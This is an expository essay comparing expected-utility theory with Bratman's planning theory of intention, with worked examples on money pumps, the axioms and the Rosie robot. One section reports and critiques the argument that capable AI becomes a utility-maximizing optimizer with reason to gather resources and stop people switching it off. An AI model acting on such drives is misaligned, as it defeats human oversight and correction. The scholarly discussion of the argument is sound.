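# Planning agency and expected-utility maximization as models of bounded agents

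## Two models of how an agent chooses over time

Expected-utility theory and planning theory are two accounts of how an agent, human or artificial, decides what to do. Expected-utility theory, the orthodox account among decision theorists, models an agent who always chooses the option that scores best on a single measure of value, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Planning theory, which goes back to Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), models an agent with limited time and computing power who settles some questions in advance, leaves others open, and mostly sticks to what she has settled.

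The two models treat a case from Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* differently. A traveller who lives near Washington has bought train tickets and booked a hotel for a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical. Then one of her favourite artists announces a show in the Washington area, and she can't do both.

An expected-utility maximizer treats the concert as a new option. She estimates how good each option would be from now on, allowing for the chance that the concert sells out, and chooses the better one. Her hotel booking matters only so far as it affects what happens next, for example if there is a cancellation fee. For a planning agent, the first question is whether to reconsider her plan at all. She has already settled the weekend and arranged other things around it, so by default she carries on without comparing the concert with the musical. If the concert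 is special enough, she may think again, and may well then make the same comparison as the maximizer. Cariani calls reopening the plan "reconsideration" and distinguishes it from "revision", which is actually changing the plan, since the agent can reconsider and still go to New York.

Both travellers may end up at the theatre. But if a fresh comparison would favour the concert and the planning agent doesn't make one, the planning agent still goes to the theatre while the expected-utility maximizer goes to the concert.

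### Utilities, credences and the formula

Expected-utility theory starts from preferences, which are comparisons between options. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, when both hold. Some options are lotteries, which assign a probability to each of several outcomes. The lottery pA + (1−p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

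Lotteries can be used to measure how strongly an agent prefers one option to another, which a ranking alone leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam has utility 0, the utility of Bangkok is found by offering her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusting the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4, because 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so 1, 4 and 5 would serve as well as 0, 3/4 and 1. The relative distances between utilities are not arbitrary, because they can change which lottery is better. An even chance of items scored 2 and 4 averages 3, which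 beats the 2.5 from an even chance of items scored 0 and 5. Raising the top score from 5 to 10 keeps the items in the same order, but the second lottery then averages 5 and is the better one.

Outside a casino nobody hands the agent the probabilities, so the theory uses her credences: probabilities that measure how strongly she believes each thing. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, writes the expected utility of an act a in a form equivalent to this:

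EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) U(s, a)

The sum runs over the possible states s of the world. Cr(s) is the agent's credence in s, and U(s, a) is the utility of the outcome if she does a in state s.

In a version of the traveller's choice with invented numbers, the New York trip is worth 8 to her whether or not the concert sells out. The concert is worth 10 if she gets a seat, but if she cancels New York and finds no seats, she has a dull weekend worth 2. Her credence that seats remain is 0.7, so the concert has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and she goes to New York. If she then reads that the venue has added seats and her credence rises to 0.8, the concert's expected utility rises to 8.4 and she should cancel. The two options are equally good at a credence of 0.75. A maximizer who hears several conflicting reports about ticket sales may therefore change her choice several times before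 the train leaves.

### The axioms and what the theorem proves

So far this assumes that the agent weighs utilities by probabilities. Why suppose that any agent does? The usual answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It relies on four conditions on preferences, which Bales gives in roughly this form:

- Completeness: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
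- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. She will give up a sure middling option for a good enough chance of the best one, and won't if the risk of the worst is too high.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third option into both sides leaves her preference as it was.

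People dispute all of these axioms to some degree. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, where an agent neither prefers one option nor counts the two as equal. Continuity seems wrong to anyone who thinks no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10, though the same people would presumably accept the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill.

Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s. The agent chooses first between lotteries L1 and L2, then between L3 and L4. A draw from a hundred numbered tickets determines each lottery's prize.

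| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose the sure $2,400 in L2 over L1, but choose L3 over L4. No utility function fits both choices, because preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34 u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse. The last column is the same within each pair, so Independence requires the agent to ignore it, and the two pairs are identical without it.

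The theorem concerns an agent's preferences over all the lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. The preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for A as for B. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Theorems of this kind are called representation theorems because they show when a numerical function can represent a set of preferences.

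The theorem describes agents that satisfy the axioms. For Allais's choosers, it implies only that no such u exists, not that they should change their preferences. It takes a separate argument, with its own assumptions, to show that an agent who violates the axioms is open to a money pump (a series of trades, known in advance, that leads the agent by its own preferences to a sure loss). The theorem also doesn't restrict what the outcomes can be.

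Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage dropped that assumption and used a longer list of axioms to derive both a utility function and a unique set of credences. If an agent would rather win a prize when a coin lands heads than win the same prize when it lands tails, she presumably thinks heads is more likely. So an observer who knows enough about the preferences of an agent who satisfies Savage's axioms can, in principle, infer her beliefs as well as her values.

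### Computing expected utility and acting as if

The claim that an agent maximizes expected utility can mean that it calculates each act's expected utility from stored credences and utilities, then picks the act with the highest. It can also mean that the agent's choices match the results of such a calculation, whatever process produces them. The representation theorems support only this second, "as if" reading. For example, a machine that looked up every choice in an enormous table could satisfy all four axioms without containing any utilities.

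Bales uses the weaker reading because he wants to predict what AI systems would do, and their internal workings don't matter for prediction. This use of the theory is slightly unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats the theory as an account of how people should decide, and notes that classical economics often takes it as an account of how they do decide. Arguments about future AI combine both uses when they take a standard of rational choice and infer that sufficiently capable systems will meet it.

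The difference between the readings matters for the comparison with planning. A planning agent doesn't calculate the expected utility of every option at every moment. It is harder to tell whether her behaviour still fits some utility function, and the fact that she plans doesn't make the answer obvious.

### Choices in sequence

The formula scores one act at one time. Decision theorists represent a series of choices as a tree. Each node is a point where the agent chooses or learns something, and each branch is a way things can go from there.

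The standard example is Ulysses, who has to sail past the island of the sirens. At the first node, he can have the crew tie him to the mast and get home with some humiliation, or he can sail unrestrained. If he sails unrestrained, he reaches a second node, where he hears the song and either sails on or stays on the island for good. Before setting out, he values getting home unrestrained at 10, getting home tied to the mast at 8, and staying on the island at 0. He knows that the song will change what he wants.

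Backward induction solves the tree from its far end. At the second node, Ulysses will have heard the song and will stay on the island, so he can replace that node with a 0. At the first node, he then has a choice between 8 and 0, and he asks for the rope. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts his own later choices and picks the best course given those predictions. A naive Ulysses would see three paths, set off towards the one worth 10, and end up with 0.

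Ulysses needs the rope because his preferences change. An agent who satisfies the axioms, keeps the same preferences and updates her credences by the standard rule does not need one. The economist Peter Hammond argued in the 1970s and 1980s that such an agent, and only such an agent, can follow through on whatever path she judged best at the start. If the traveller were an ideal agent of this kind, she could work out a complete strategy when she first thought of New York, with an instruction for every event that might matter, including rival concerts. Choosing afresh on the day would then lead her to the same action as following the instruction.

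Nobody has a strategy like that, because the decision tree is too large. Thirty two-way choices in a row produce just over a billion paths, even without counting anything the agent might learn on the way. One response, in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026), is to model bounded agents with truncated decision trees, where a subjective evaluation replaces everything beyond the cut. Planning theory changes other parts of the model as well as the size of the tree.

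### Intentions, desires and partial plans

An agent is bounded when it has limited time, memory and computation. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) describe the limit in terms of speed, saying that a bounded agent can't perform arbitrarily large computations in constant time. They allow that computing the best available act at each instant may be a plausible model of an agent without such limits. But the world keeps changing while a bounded agent deliberates, and the longer she takes, the more likely it is that an assumption behind her calculation has stopped being true.

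The planning model adds intentions to the agent's beliefs and desires. A desire is something she weighs when she deliberates, while an intention is a commitment to a future action. The traveller can reasonably want to see the musical and hear the concert even though she knows she can't do both, but she can't reasonably intend to do both. Once she intends to go to New York, the question of how to spend the weekend is settled unless something reopens it, and she moves on to how to get there. When the day comes, the intention will normally control what she does, whereas a desire would only have been one consideration among several.

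Not everyone thinks this needs a separate attitude. Donald Davidson compared an intention to "an interim report", the agent's current judgment about what is best, which does not bind her if her view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman replies in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* that this comparison overlooks a pressure towards stability. An agent who kept reconsidering her earlier decisions would find them little help in saving effort or coordinating with other people. He claims that she will normally be disposed not to reconsider unless her beliefs or desires change in a relevant way, and in some cases not even when she learns something new. Other philosophers hold that intentions are nothing more than combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani thinks this dispute matters little to anyone designing an artificial agent, because an intention does a different job from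 a mere desire whatever it is made of, and that is reason enough to include it separately in the design. This seems right, at least for comparing models of choice.

Intentions are grouped into plans, which are usually partial. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, someone decides to buy a book on the way back from a lecture but leaves open which route to take and which credit card to use. She may also have nothing planned for the hours between an afternoon meeting and picking up her child from school. Such gaps are sensible for an agent who can't foresee much, since she will often have to change details she fixes a week ahead. But she can't leave them all open indefinitely. She needs a way to pay by the time she gets to the till, so the plan leaves her with a small, definite problem to solve. It also narrows the options she considers.

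### What hangs on the choice of model

A well-known argument for expecting a catastrophe from advanced AI relies on the expected-utility model. According to the argument, highly capable systems won't let others exploit them, and only an expected-utility maximizer is safe from exploitation, so highly capable systems will behave as if they maximize expected utility. Bales, who traces this reasoning to the AI researchers Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks that it fails as it stands. The next step in the argument for catastrophe is that a system that maximizes some utility function will be a world-state optimizer, meaning an agent that selects actions for their effect on how the world ends up, with no built-in limit on scope or means. Such an agent would have reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, almost whatever its goal.

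The representation theorem does not support the second step, because it applies equally well to a utility function that rewards keeping a promise and one that rewards filling the planet with factories. Planning theory casts doubt on the first step. Humans are the most capable agents we have long experience with, and on Bratman's account they rely on partial plans that they mostly don't reconsider. Anyone who wants to forecast the behaviour of capable machines from utility maximization therefore has to show either that this kind of planning is itself a way of maximizing with tightly limited resources, or that it makes agents do badly enough that training, or their own efforts at improvement, would remove the habit.

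## The case that capable agents will maximize expected utility

The argument from exploitation to expected-utility maximization usually goes by the name of the coherence argument. Its steps are:

1. If an agent's choices don't fit expected-utility maximization, there are situations in which it will follow a dominated strategy, meaning a course of choices that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
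2. Sufficiently capable agents don't follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will choose as if they maximize expected utility.

### From axioms to vulnerabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from axioms, but it is hard to see why a machine produced by a long, messy development process would obey any particular set of them. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, therefore replaced the axioms with "vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is something that uses up a system's resources without advancing the system's own goals. Space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal, so almost any system has a reason not to waste them.

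One of Omohundro's examples is a bird that took its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, natural selection would have removed the habit, but selection only works on situations that arise. A self-improving AI could inspect its own design, and Omohundro expects it to look for weaknesses that nothing has yet exposed. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, adds that adversaries put pressure on an agent because they profit from finding its irrationalities. In the talk, Omohundro says the system has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". The paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2008), goes beyond the conclusion that self-improving systems will act as if they maximize expected utility, and predicts that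 they will represent their goals explicitly as utility functions.

The best-known version of the argument is Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which he wrote for the explanatory website Arbital and republished in 2019. He describes a large family of theorems, each linking the avoidance of some self-defeating behaviour to part of the expected-utility model. He thinks the theorems all point to the same structure and that no rival theory has comparable support. In a footnote, he concedes that his own demonstrations are intuitive arguments that such theorems should exist, and that a mathematician wouldn't count them as proofs.

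The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends each of the four axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

### Paying to go in a circle

An agent has cyclic preferences if she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It's easy to end up with such preferences. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker choosing between cups A, B and C, which have one, two and three lumps of sugar. She can't taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, and when she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between A and C, and because she has a sweet tooth, she prefers C.

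Suppose she has cup A and ten coins, and would pay a coin to satisfy any of her preferences. A trader makes her three offers, each for a fee of one coin.

| Trade | Her reason for accepting | What she has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | She prefers C to A | C and 9 coins |
| C for B | She prefers B to C | B and 8 coins |
| B for A | She prefers A to B | A and 7 coins |

She has the cup she started with and three fewer coins, and the trader can start again. If she had refused every offer, she would still have A and all ten coins.

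Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up some money, time or effort, perhaps a tiny amount, to get it. On that assumption, she can't protect herself by never paying for a trade.

A bigger problem is that this pump only works on an agent who treats each offer as the last. If the coffee drinker knows about all three offers, she can use backward induction to see that she would accept the final trade and end up with A and seven coins. So when the trader offers B for C, she is choosing between that result and keeping C with nine coins, and she keeps C. She therefore makes only the first trade, paying one coin for a cup she prefers, which is an ordinary purchase. If the trader hides the later offers from her, her loss might only show that he knew more than she did.

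### A pump that survives foresight

Gustafsson's answer is to have the trader ask for money first. In his "Upfront Money Pump", the coffee drinker again starts with A and ten coins, and she knows the whole schedule in advance:

- Node 1: she can pay one coin and keep A, which ends the dealings, or go on.
- Node 2: she can swap A for B at no charge, which ends the dealings, or go on.
- Node 3: she can swap A for C at no charge, or keep A.

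At node 3, she would take C, because she prefers it to A. At node 2, she would be choosing between B now and C later, and she would take B. So at node 1, she is choosing between A with nine coins and B with ten. She prefers A to B by more than a coin, so she pays the trader not to make the later offers. Yet refusing all three offers would have left her with A and all ten coins.

A well-known worry about backward induction is that she could reach node 3 only by making a mistake earlier, so it is unclear why she should expect to choose sensibly there. This pump avoids the worry because each choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealings. She only has to trust herself at nodes she could reach by choosing rationally. Suppose she could reach node 3 without making a mistake. Then she could trust herself to take C there, which would make refusing B at node 2 a mistake, contradicting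 the supposition. Similarly, if she could reach node 2 without making a mistake, she would take B there, which would make refusing to pay at node 1 a mistake, again a contradiction.

One might object that she does nothing wrong by paying, since she could not make her later self refuse. Gustafsson accepts that paying looks rational given her preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves because they prevent her from getting the cup of A for free. This reply seems right if only the options still open to her should guide each choice, but an agent who resolved at the start to refuse every offer, and kept to that plan, would keep her coin.

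She could also claim that getting A after refusing a free A is a different outcome from simply getting A, and that she likes it less. Gustafsson points out that if outcomes could be redescribed like this without limit, no series of choices would count as irrational. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference.

### The pump for Independence

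Yudkowsky uses a variant of Allais's lotteries. Most people prefer $1 million for certain (A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (B). Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss, where heads pays nothing and tails gives the agent A or B. If an agent prefers A to B, Independence requires her to prefer the coin toss for A to the coin toss for B.

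In Yudkowsky's pump, a switch initially set to A determines which prize she gets if the coin lands tails. Before the toss, she pays a penny to set it to B. The coin lands tails, she now prefers the certain million, and she pays another penny to set it back to A. Foresight is enough to defeat this version too, because if she knew she would switch back, she would see no point in paying the first penny.

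Gustafsson's version again puts the payment first. The agent starts with the coin toss for B. Before the toss, the trader offers to go away for a penny. If she refuses and the coin lands tails, he will offer to swap B for A at no charge, and she knows she would accept. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to choosing the coin toss for A. She prefers the coin toss for B, even with a penny less, so she pays. If she had refused both offers, she would have kept both the coin toss for B and her penny, however the coin landed.

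This only shows that she shouldn't reverse her preference between A and B when each becomes part of a coin toss. The representation theorem also requires that she not be indifferent between the two coin tosses if she prefers A to B. Gustafsson therefore makes A slightly worse, by so little that she still prefers it to B. She now prefers the coin toss with B to the one with the worsened A, which is a reversal, so the same pump applies.

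This last step relies on Transitivity, and the full argument for this form of Independence also relies on Completeness. Gustafsson has a separate money pump for Completeness, but critics deny that it would exploit a careful agent. If they are right, their objection also weakens his arguments for the other axioms. The money pump against strictly cyclic preferences would still work, because it doesn't rely on Completeness.

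### Credences and the Complete Class Theorem

So far, the agent has known the odds. Yudkowsky also argues that when she doesn't, her credences must obey the rules of probability. Suppose her credence is 0.6 that a coin will land heads and 0.7 that it will land tails. She should then be willing to trade one apple for 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04, even though she will end up with 0.8 apples either way. If instead her credences in all the results add up to 0.9, she will refuse to trade one apple for a guaranteed 1.1 apples, because 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99.

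These examples assume that she multiplies values by credences. Yudkowsky points to the Complete Class Theorem, a result by the statistician Abraham Wald, to justify this. He says that, as far as he understands the matter, the theorem is "the real argument", but he admits that he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration.

Suppose a stallholder has to choose her stock before she knows the weather. The table gives invented utilities for each choice.

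| Stock | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 10 | 0 |
| Umbrellas | 0 | 10 |
| Newspapers | 4 | 4 |

Neither ice cream nor umbrellas beats newspapers in both kinds of weather. But if she tosses a fair coin to decide between ice cream and umbrellas, she averages 5 in either weather, so the coin toss dominates newspapers. Newspapers also never maximize her expected utility, whatever her credence in sun. If she thinks sun is at least as likely as rain, ice cream has an expected utility of 5 or more, and otherwise umbrellas do. If newspapers were instead worth 6 in either weather, no mixture of the other two options would dominate them, and they would have the highest expected utility whenever her credence in sun was between 0.4 and 0.6.

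Wald's theorem generalizes this match between undominated options and credences. If there are finitely many states and options and the agent can randomize, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some credences that give every state a positive probability. A policy can specify what to do after each possible observation, and an undominated policy responds to observations as if the agent updated her credences by Bayes' rule.

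This theorem starts with the numbers in the table but, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's, doesn't assume probabilities for the states. The stallholder can already score every option in every state on one scale, so her preferences over those results are complete and transitive, and she already values a coin toss between two results at the average of their scores. The theorem gives an agent with such a utility scale a good reason to have credences and weigh outcomes by them, but no reason to think that an agent without one will follow a dominated strategy.

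### Continuity and the price of a tiny risk

The case is weakest for Continuity. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. Suppose she has a lottery ticket that will almost certainly get her two candy bars but carries a tiny chance of death. A trader offers to swap the ticket for two guaranteed candy bars, for a small fee. She prefers two bars minus the fee to one bar, and she prefers one bar to the ticket, so she accepts. She would pay the same fee whether the risk of death was one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

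When the risk is one in a trillion, she pays a fixed price for almost nothing. But she does get rid of a risk that she considers worse than the fee, whereas in the other pumps the agent gets nothing for her money, so here there is no sure loss. Gustafsson therefore calls this "almost" a money-pump argument. It needs an extra principle, which forbids paying a fixed price when the chance of getting anything in return is arbitrarily small. He allows that this principle may be less plausible than the rule against paying for something one could have kept for free, but he still finds it compelling.

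An agent commits the opposite violation if she would pay a fixed price for any chance, however small, of something wonderful. She might defend this by saying that the prize is infinitely better than what she has. Gustafsson replies that she should then pay any finite amount for even a tiny chance of it, which seems fanatical.

An agent can satisfy the other three axioms while putting one consideration first and using a second only to break ties. No single utility function represents her preferences. Whether or not she is fanatical, she hasn't followed a dominated strategy, so avoiding sure losses gives her no reason to change those preferences. In practice, she may differ little from an ordinary maximizer, since almost everything she does will slightly affect the consideration she puts first, and she will rarely need the tie-breaker.

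### One scale for every trade-off

The expected-utility model also appeals to people because it helps an agent achieve its goals. Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend, who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant for a five-year-old costs $1 million and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he can save more lives by moving money from the transplant to the machine. Once no such improvement is left, an observer can describe his choices with a single price per life, such as $500,000. He accepts every option that costs less than that per life and refuses every option that costs more, though this description is only approximate when some options are very large. Robert doesn't need to have such a price in mind, and he may find the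 idea of one offensive.

The same reasoning applies when an agent cares about several things. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. She would have avoided this loss if she had valued the fruit at any consistent rate, because no single rate justifies all three trades.

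Omohundro applies the idea to an agent's own design. A body has limited room for its heart and lungs. If giving the heart a little more space would help the body more than giving that space to the lungs, the heart should grow until the two gains are equal. A self-improving machine could use the same rule to divide hardware between memory and processing, or to decide which experiences to store in full, compress or forget. To compare such different benefits, it has to measure them in one unit.

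Rating options on a single scale also lets an agent stay consistent with little computation. Among a thousand options, there are about 166 million sets of three that might form a cycle, far too many to check individually. An agent who gives each option a number and always prefers the higher one can't have a cycle, and she doesn't need to store a ranking of every pair. Gustafsson compares preferences to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without holding a list of all possible sums.

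### A standard of rationality or a forecast

Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires an agent to satisfy the axioms. He assumes that preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation, however unlikely, in which they would force the agent to break a requirement of rationality. He says he is not claiming that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects.

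Omohundro and Yudkowsky want to predict what advanced AI systems will do, so it matters a great deal how likely an exploitable system is to become an expected-utility maximizer. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that the expected-utility theorem doesn't directly imply that such a system will be driven to become one. The system would have to encounter or foresee a money pump, and lose more from it than from making a repair. It would also have to choose a repair that makes it a maximizer. The coffee drinker could instead keep her cyclic tastes and avoid the trader from now on.

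Yudkowsky argues that a machine much more capable than humans may have no inconsistencies that humans can spot, so to humans it would look like an expected-utility maximizer, "at least approximately". He doesn't claim that advanced systems will be perfectly coherent, which he says is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems. His view is a reasonable default, but it concerns what people can detect. If a machine's choices are too complicated for anyone to find circular preferences in them, they may also be too complicated for anyone to work out which utility function they fit, and people need to know something about that function to forecast what the machine will do.

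Omohundro relies on the machine to find its own weaknesses, including ones that no adversary has discovered, so his condition about expense is important. Giving every option a number prevents cycles with little computation, but the numbers also have to reflect what the options would lead to. A machine with limited time and computation can lose more by working that out than by making an occasional bad trade.

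## Bratman's case that limited agents need plans

Bratman (1987) asks how our picture of rational agency changes if intentions about the future are inputs to reasoning as well as results of it. In a later summary of his argument, he challenges himself to explain why people don't just decide what to do when the time comes. An agent who did this would have beliefs and desires about next week but no intentions for it.

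Bratman gives two reasons why limited agents need plans. First, deliberation takes time, and agents often have little of it when they have to act. By deciding in advance, an agent can rely on thinking she did earlier, when she had more time. Second, people need to coordinate with each other and with themselves at other times. If Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, his wife can plan to meet him at the airport, and he can arrange the rest of his weekend around the flight.

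An agent without intentions could try to get the same fixed points by predicting her own later choices, as Ulysses does before he asks to be tied to the mast. But to predict what she will conclude on Sunday, she may have to work through the same deliberation now, without the information she will have then. A planning agent can more easily predict that she will take the flight, because she has decided to take it and she usually does what she has decided to do.

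### What settling a question saves

Suppose the traveller must decide five things for her weekend in New York: the show, the train, the hotel, the restaurant and how to spend Sunday morning. With ten options for each, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible weekends. If she needs one second to assess each weekend, assessing them all takes almost 28 hours. Once she has settled the show, the train and the hotel, only 10² = 100 combinations remain, which she can assess in under two minutes.

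This saving depends on the decisions affecting one another. A late show rules out an early dinner across town, and a hotel near the station makes some Sunday morning activities easier than others. If the best option on each list didn't depend on her other choices, she could go through each list of ten separately and assess only fifty options, with or without a plan.

She may miss the best weekend, since it could be among the 99,900 combinations she no longer considers. And her three decisions save her work only if she sticks to them. If she reopens all three whenever she reads about another hotel, she has to consider all 100,000 combinations again each time.

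### Consistency, coherence and stability

In Bratman's theory, a rational agent's plans have to meet three demands. One is consistency, meaning that she could carry out all her plans together in a world where her beliefs are true. This allows her to take them as given when she makes her next decision. Whether plans are consistent can depend on how detailed they are. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book afterwards, but not with a plan simply to buy the book, because a credit card would do.

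Another demand is means–end coherence. The agent has to keep filling in her plans with the steps she believes they now require, just as the book buyer has to choose how to pay before she gets to the till.

Bratman's flight shows how plans and expected-utility weighing work together. He plans to fly out on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he has also planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out. That leaves a taxi or a bus after the meeting, and he compares their speed and convenience with their cost. Expected-utility theory describes this kind of weighing, which he applies only to the options his plans have left open.

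Bratman says that intentions provide "framework reasons", which affect what an agent deliberates about. They don't count in favour of an action the way its speed or low cost does. If they did, an agent could give herself a reason to do something pointless just by deciding to do it. Framework reasons have force because planning as a whole helps satisfy her rational desires.

The third demand is stability, since plans would do little for her if she constantly reopened them. Stability is a matter of degree. She has to reconsider if she learns that she can no longer carry out her plan, but normally has no reason to if she learns of another advantage to it. Bratman is most interested in the cases in between, such as when someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert arrives to find that the tickets cost more than she expected, though she can still afford them.

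In such cases, people rarely deliberate about whether to deliberate. They rely on habits that determine which changes get their attention. Bratman judges these habits by their long-term effects. A good habit leads an agent to reconsider a plan mainly when the improvement is worth the trouble, which can be considerable because she may have adjusted several other plans to fit it. It should also make her reliable. People will go out of their way to have lunch with someone who generally turns up, and someone who knows that she finishes what she starts has more reason to put in the first hard year on a book.

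An agent can therefore reasonably act on an intention that she would reasonably have dropped if she had stopped to think about it.

### The 1988 architecture

Bratman and colleagues turned the theory into a high-level design for an artificial agent. They thought two research traditions had each dealt with half of the problem. AI researchers had written programs that searched for a sequence of actions to reach a given goal, and had usually assumed that nothing else would change while the program was planning. Decision theorists had studied how to choose from a list of alternatives, but took the list as given. An agent in a changing world has to do both, and do them quickly enough.

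The design has four stores of information: the agent's beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a plan library, which holds recipes for getting things done. An agent whose library has a recipe for an omelette doesn't intend to make one tonight unless it has also adopted a plan to do so.

Options pass through the system as follows:

1. The means–end reasoner takes a partial plan and proposes ways to fill it in. It can do this early, but it must do it before the plan is in danger of failing for lack of a necessary step.
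2. The opportunity analyzer proposes options in response to changes in the environment. These options needn't serve any existing plan, and they include ways of avoiding new threats.
3. The compatibility filter checks each proposed option against the agent's plans. Options that fit go on to deliberation.
4. The filter override checks the same options in parallel for signs that one of them deserves attention even if it conflicts with a plan. An incompatible option that has such a sign also goes on to deliberation, along with the intention it conflicts with. The agent ignores any other incompatible option.
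5. The deliberation process weighs the options that reach it and produces an intention, which the agent adds to its plans.

The traveller's opportunity analyzer proposes the concert near Washington, but her compatibility filter blocks it because she will be in New York. If her override is sensitive to favourite artists, the concert gets through anyway, and she compares it with the musical.

The design doesn't specify how deliberation works. Cariani assumes it involves some kind of expected-value calculation, which is compatible with the rest of the design. Such an agent could therefore calculate expected values every time it deliberates and still leave most options unexamined.

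Checking compatibility must also take little computation. Bratman and colleagues suggest checking only whether an option overlaps in time and place with something the agent already intends to do, which a computer can often work out efficiently. They also allow for filters that are "leaky", letting through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, or "clogged", blocking some that don't.

Sometimes the agent learns that it can't carry out a plan. If the plan was a means to something else it intends, the larger plan has a gap that the means–end reasoner must fill. Otherwise, the desire behind the abandoned plan may still lead the agent to deliberate again when an opportunity comes up. Bratman and colleagues leave open how the agent should monitor its plans for such failures.

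### Rosie and the broken terminal

Bratman and colleagues call an agent "cautious" when an option incompatible with its plans leads it to reconsider them, and "bold" when it carries on regardless. To show that either can be a mistake, they describe Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. The first of her several jobs is to fix a terminal with a faulty display. Picture tubes often burn out, so she decides to replace the tube and brings a new one. The table shows six things that could happen when she arrives.

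| What Rosie finds | Does she reconsider? | Is there a better option? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Yes | Yes, turning it up is far cheaper | Caution pays |
| She could repair the old tube | Yes | Yes, but the gain is smaller than the cost of working this out | Caution doesn't pay |
| She could repair the old tube, but it would probably fail again soon | Yes | No | Caution doesn't pay |
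| There is a spare tube on site, worse than hers | No | No | Boldness pays |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing the two would be easy | No | Yes, and worth the comparison | Boldness doesn't pay |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing the two would keep her from important work | No | Yes, but not worth the comparison | Boldness pays |

In the last case, Rosie installs the worse of two tubes, though she would have chosen the better one if she had thought about it. But thinking about it and then switching would have been worse overall than continuing with the job. Bratman and colleagues conclude that a well-designed agent deserves no criticism for ending up in this position.

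They also don't expect even a good design to avoid the other mistakes. Suppose that reconsidering takes Rosie five minutes, and that one time in ten it leads her to a repair that saves an hour. Over ten jobs, she spends fifty minutes reconsidering and saves sixty, so she gains ten minutes overall even though nine of the ten deliberations don't lead to a better repair. If the better repair saved only forty minutes, she would do better never to reconsider, even though she would then miss that repair whenever it was available.

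A designer can set the override differently for different kinds of option. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever she might not need a new one. If one new tube is much like another, she should probably use the one she brought. Within each kind, though, making her less likely to waste time reconsidering makes her more likely to miss something worthwhile. Bratman and colleagues suggest in a footnote that she might eventually adjust the settings herself, raising the thresholds if too many of her deliberations are fruitless and lowering them if she notices too many missed opportunities.

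### A cheap test that has to make mistakes

The override examines incompatible options so that the agent doesn't have to deliberate about all of them. If examining them took as much effort as deliberating, the agent would save nothing and might as well compare all its options from the start.

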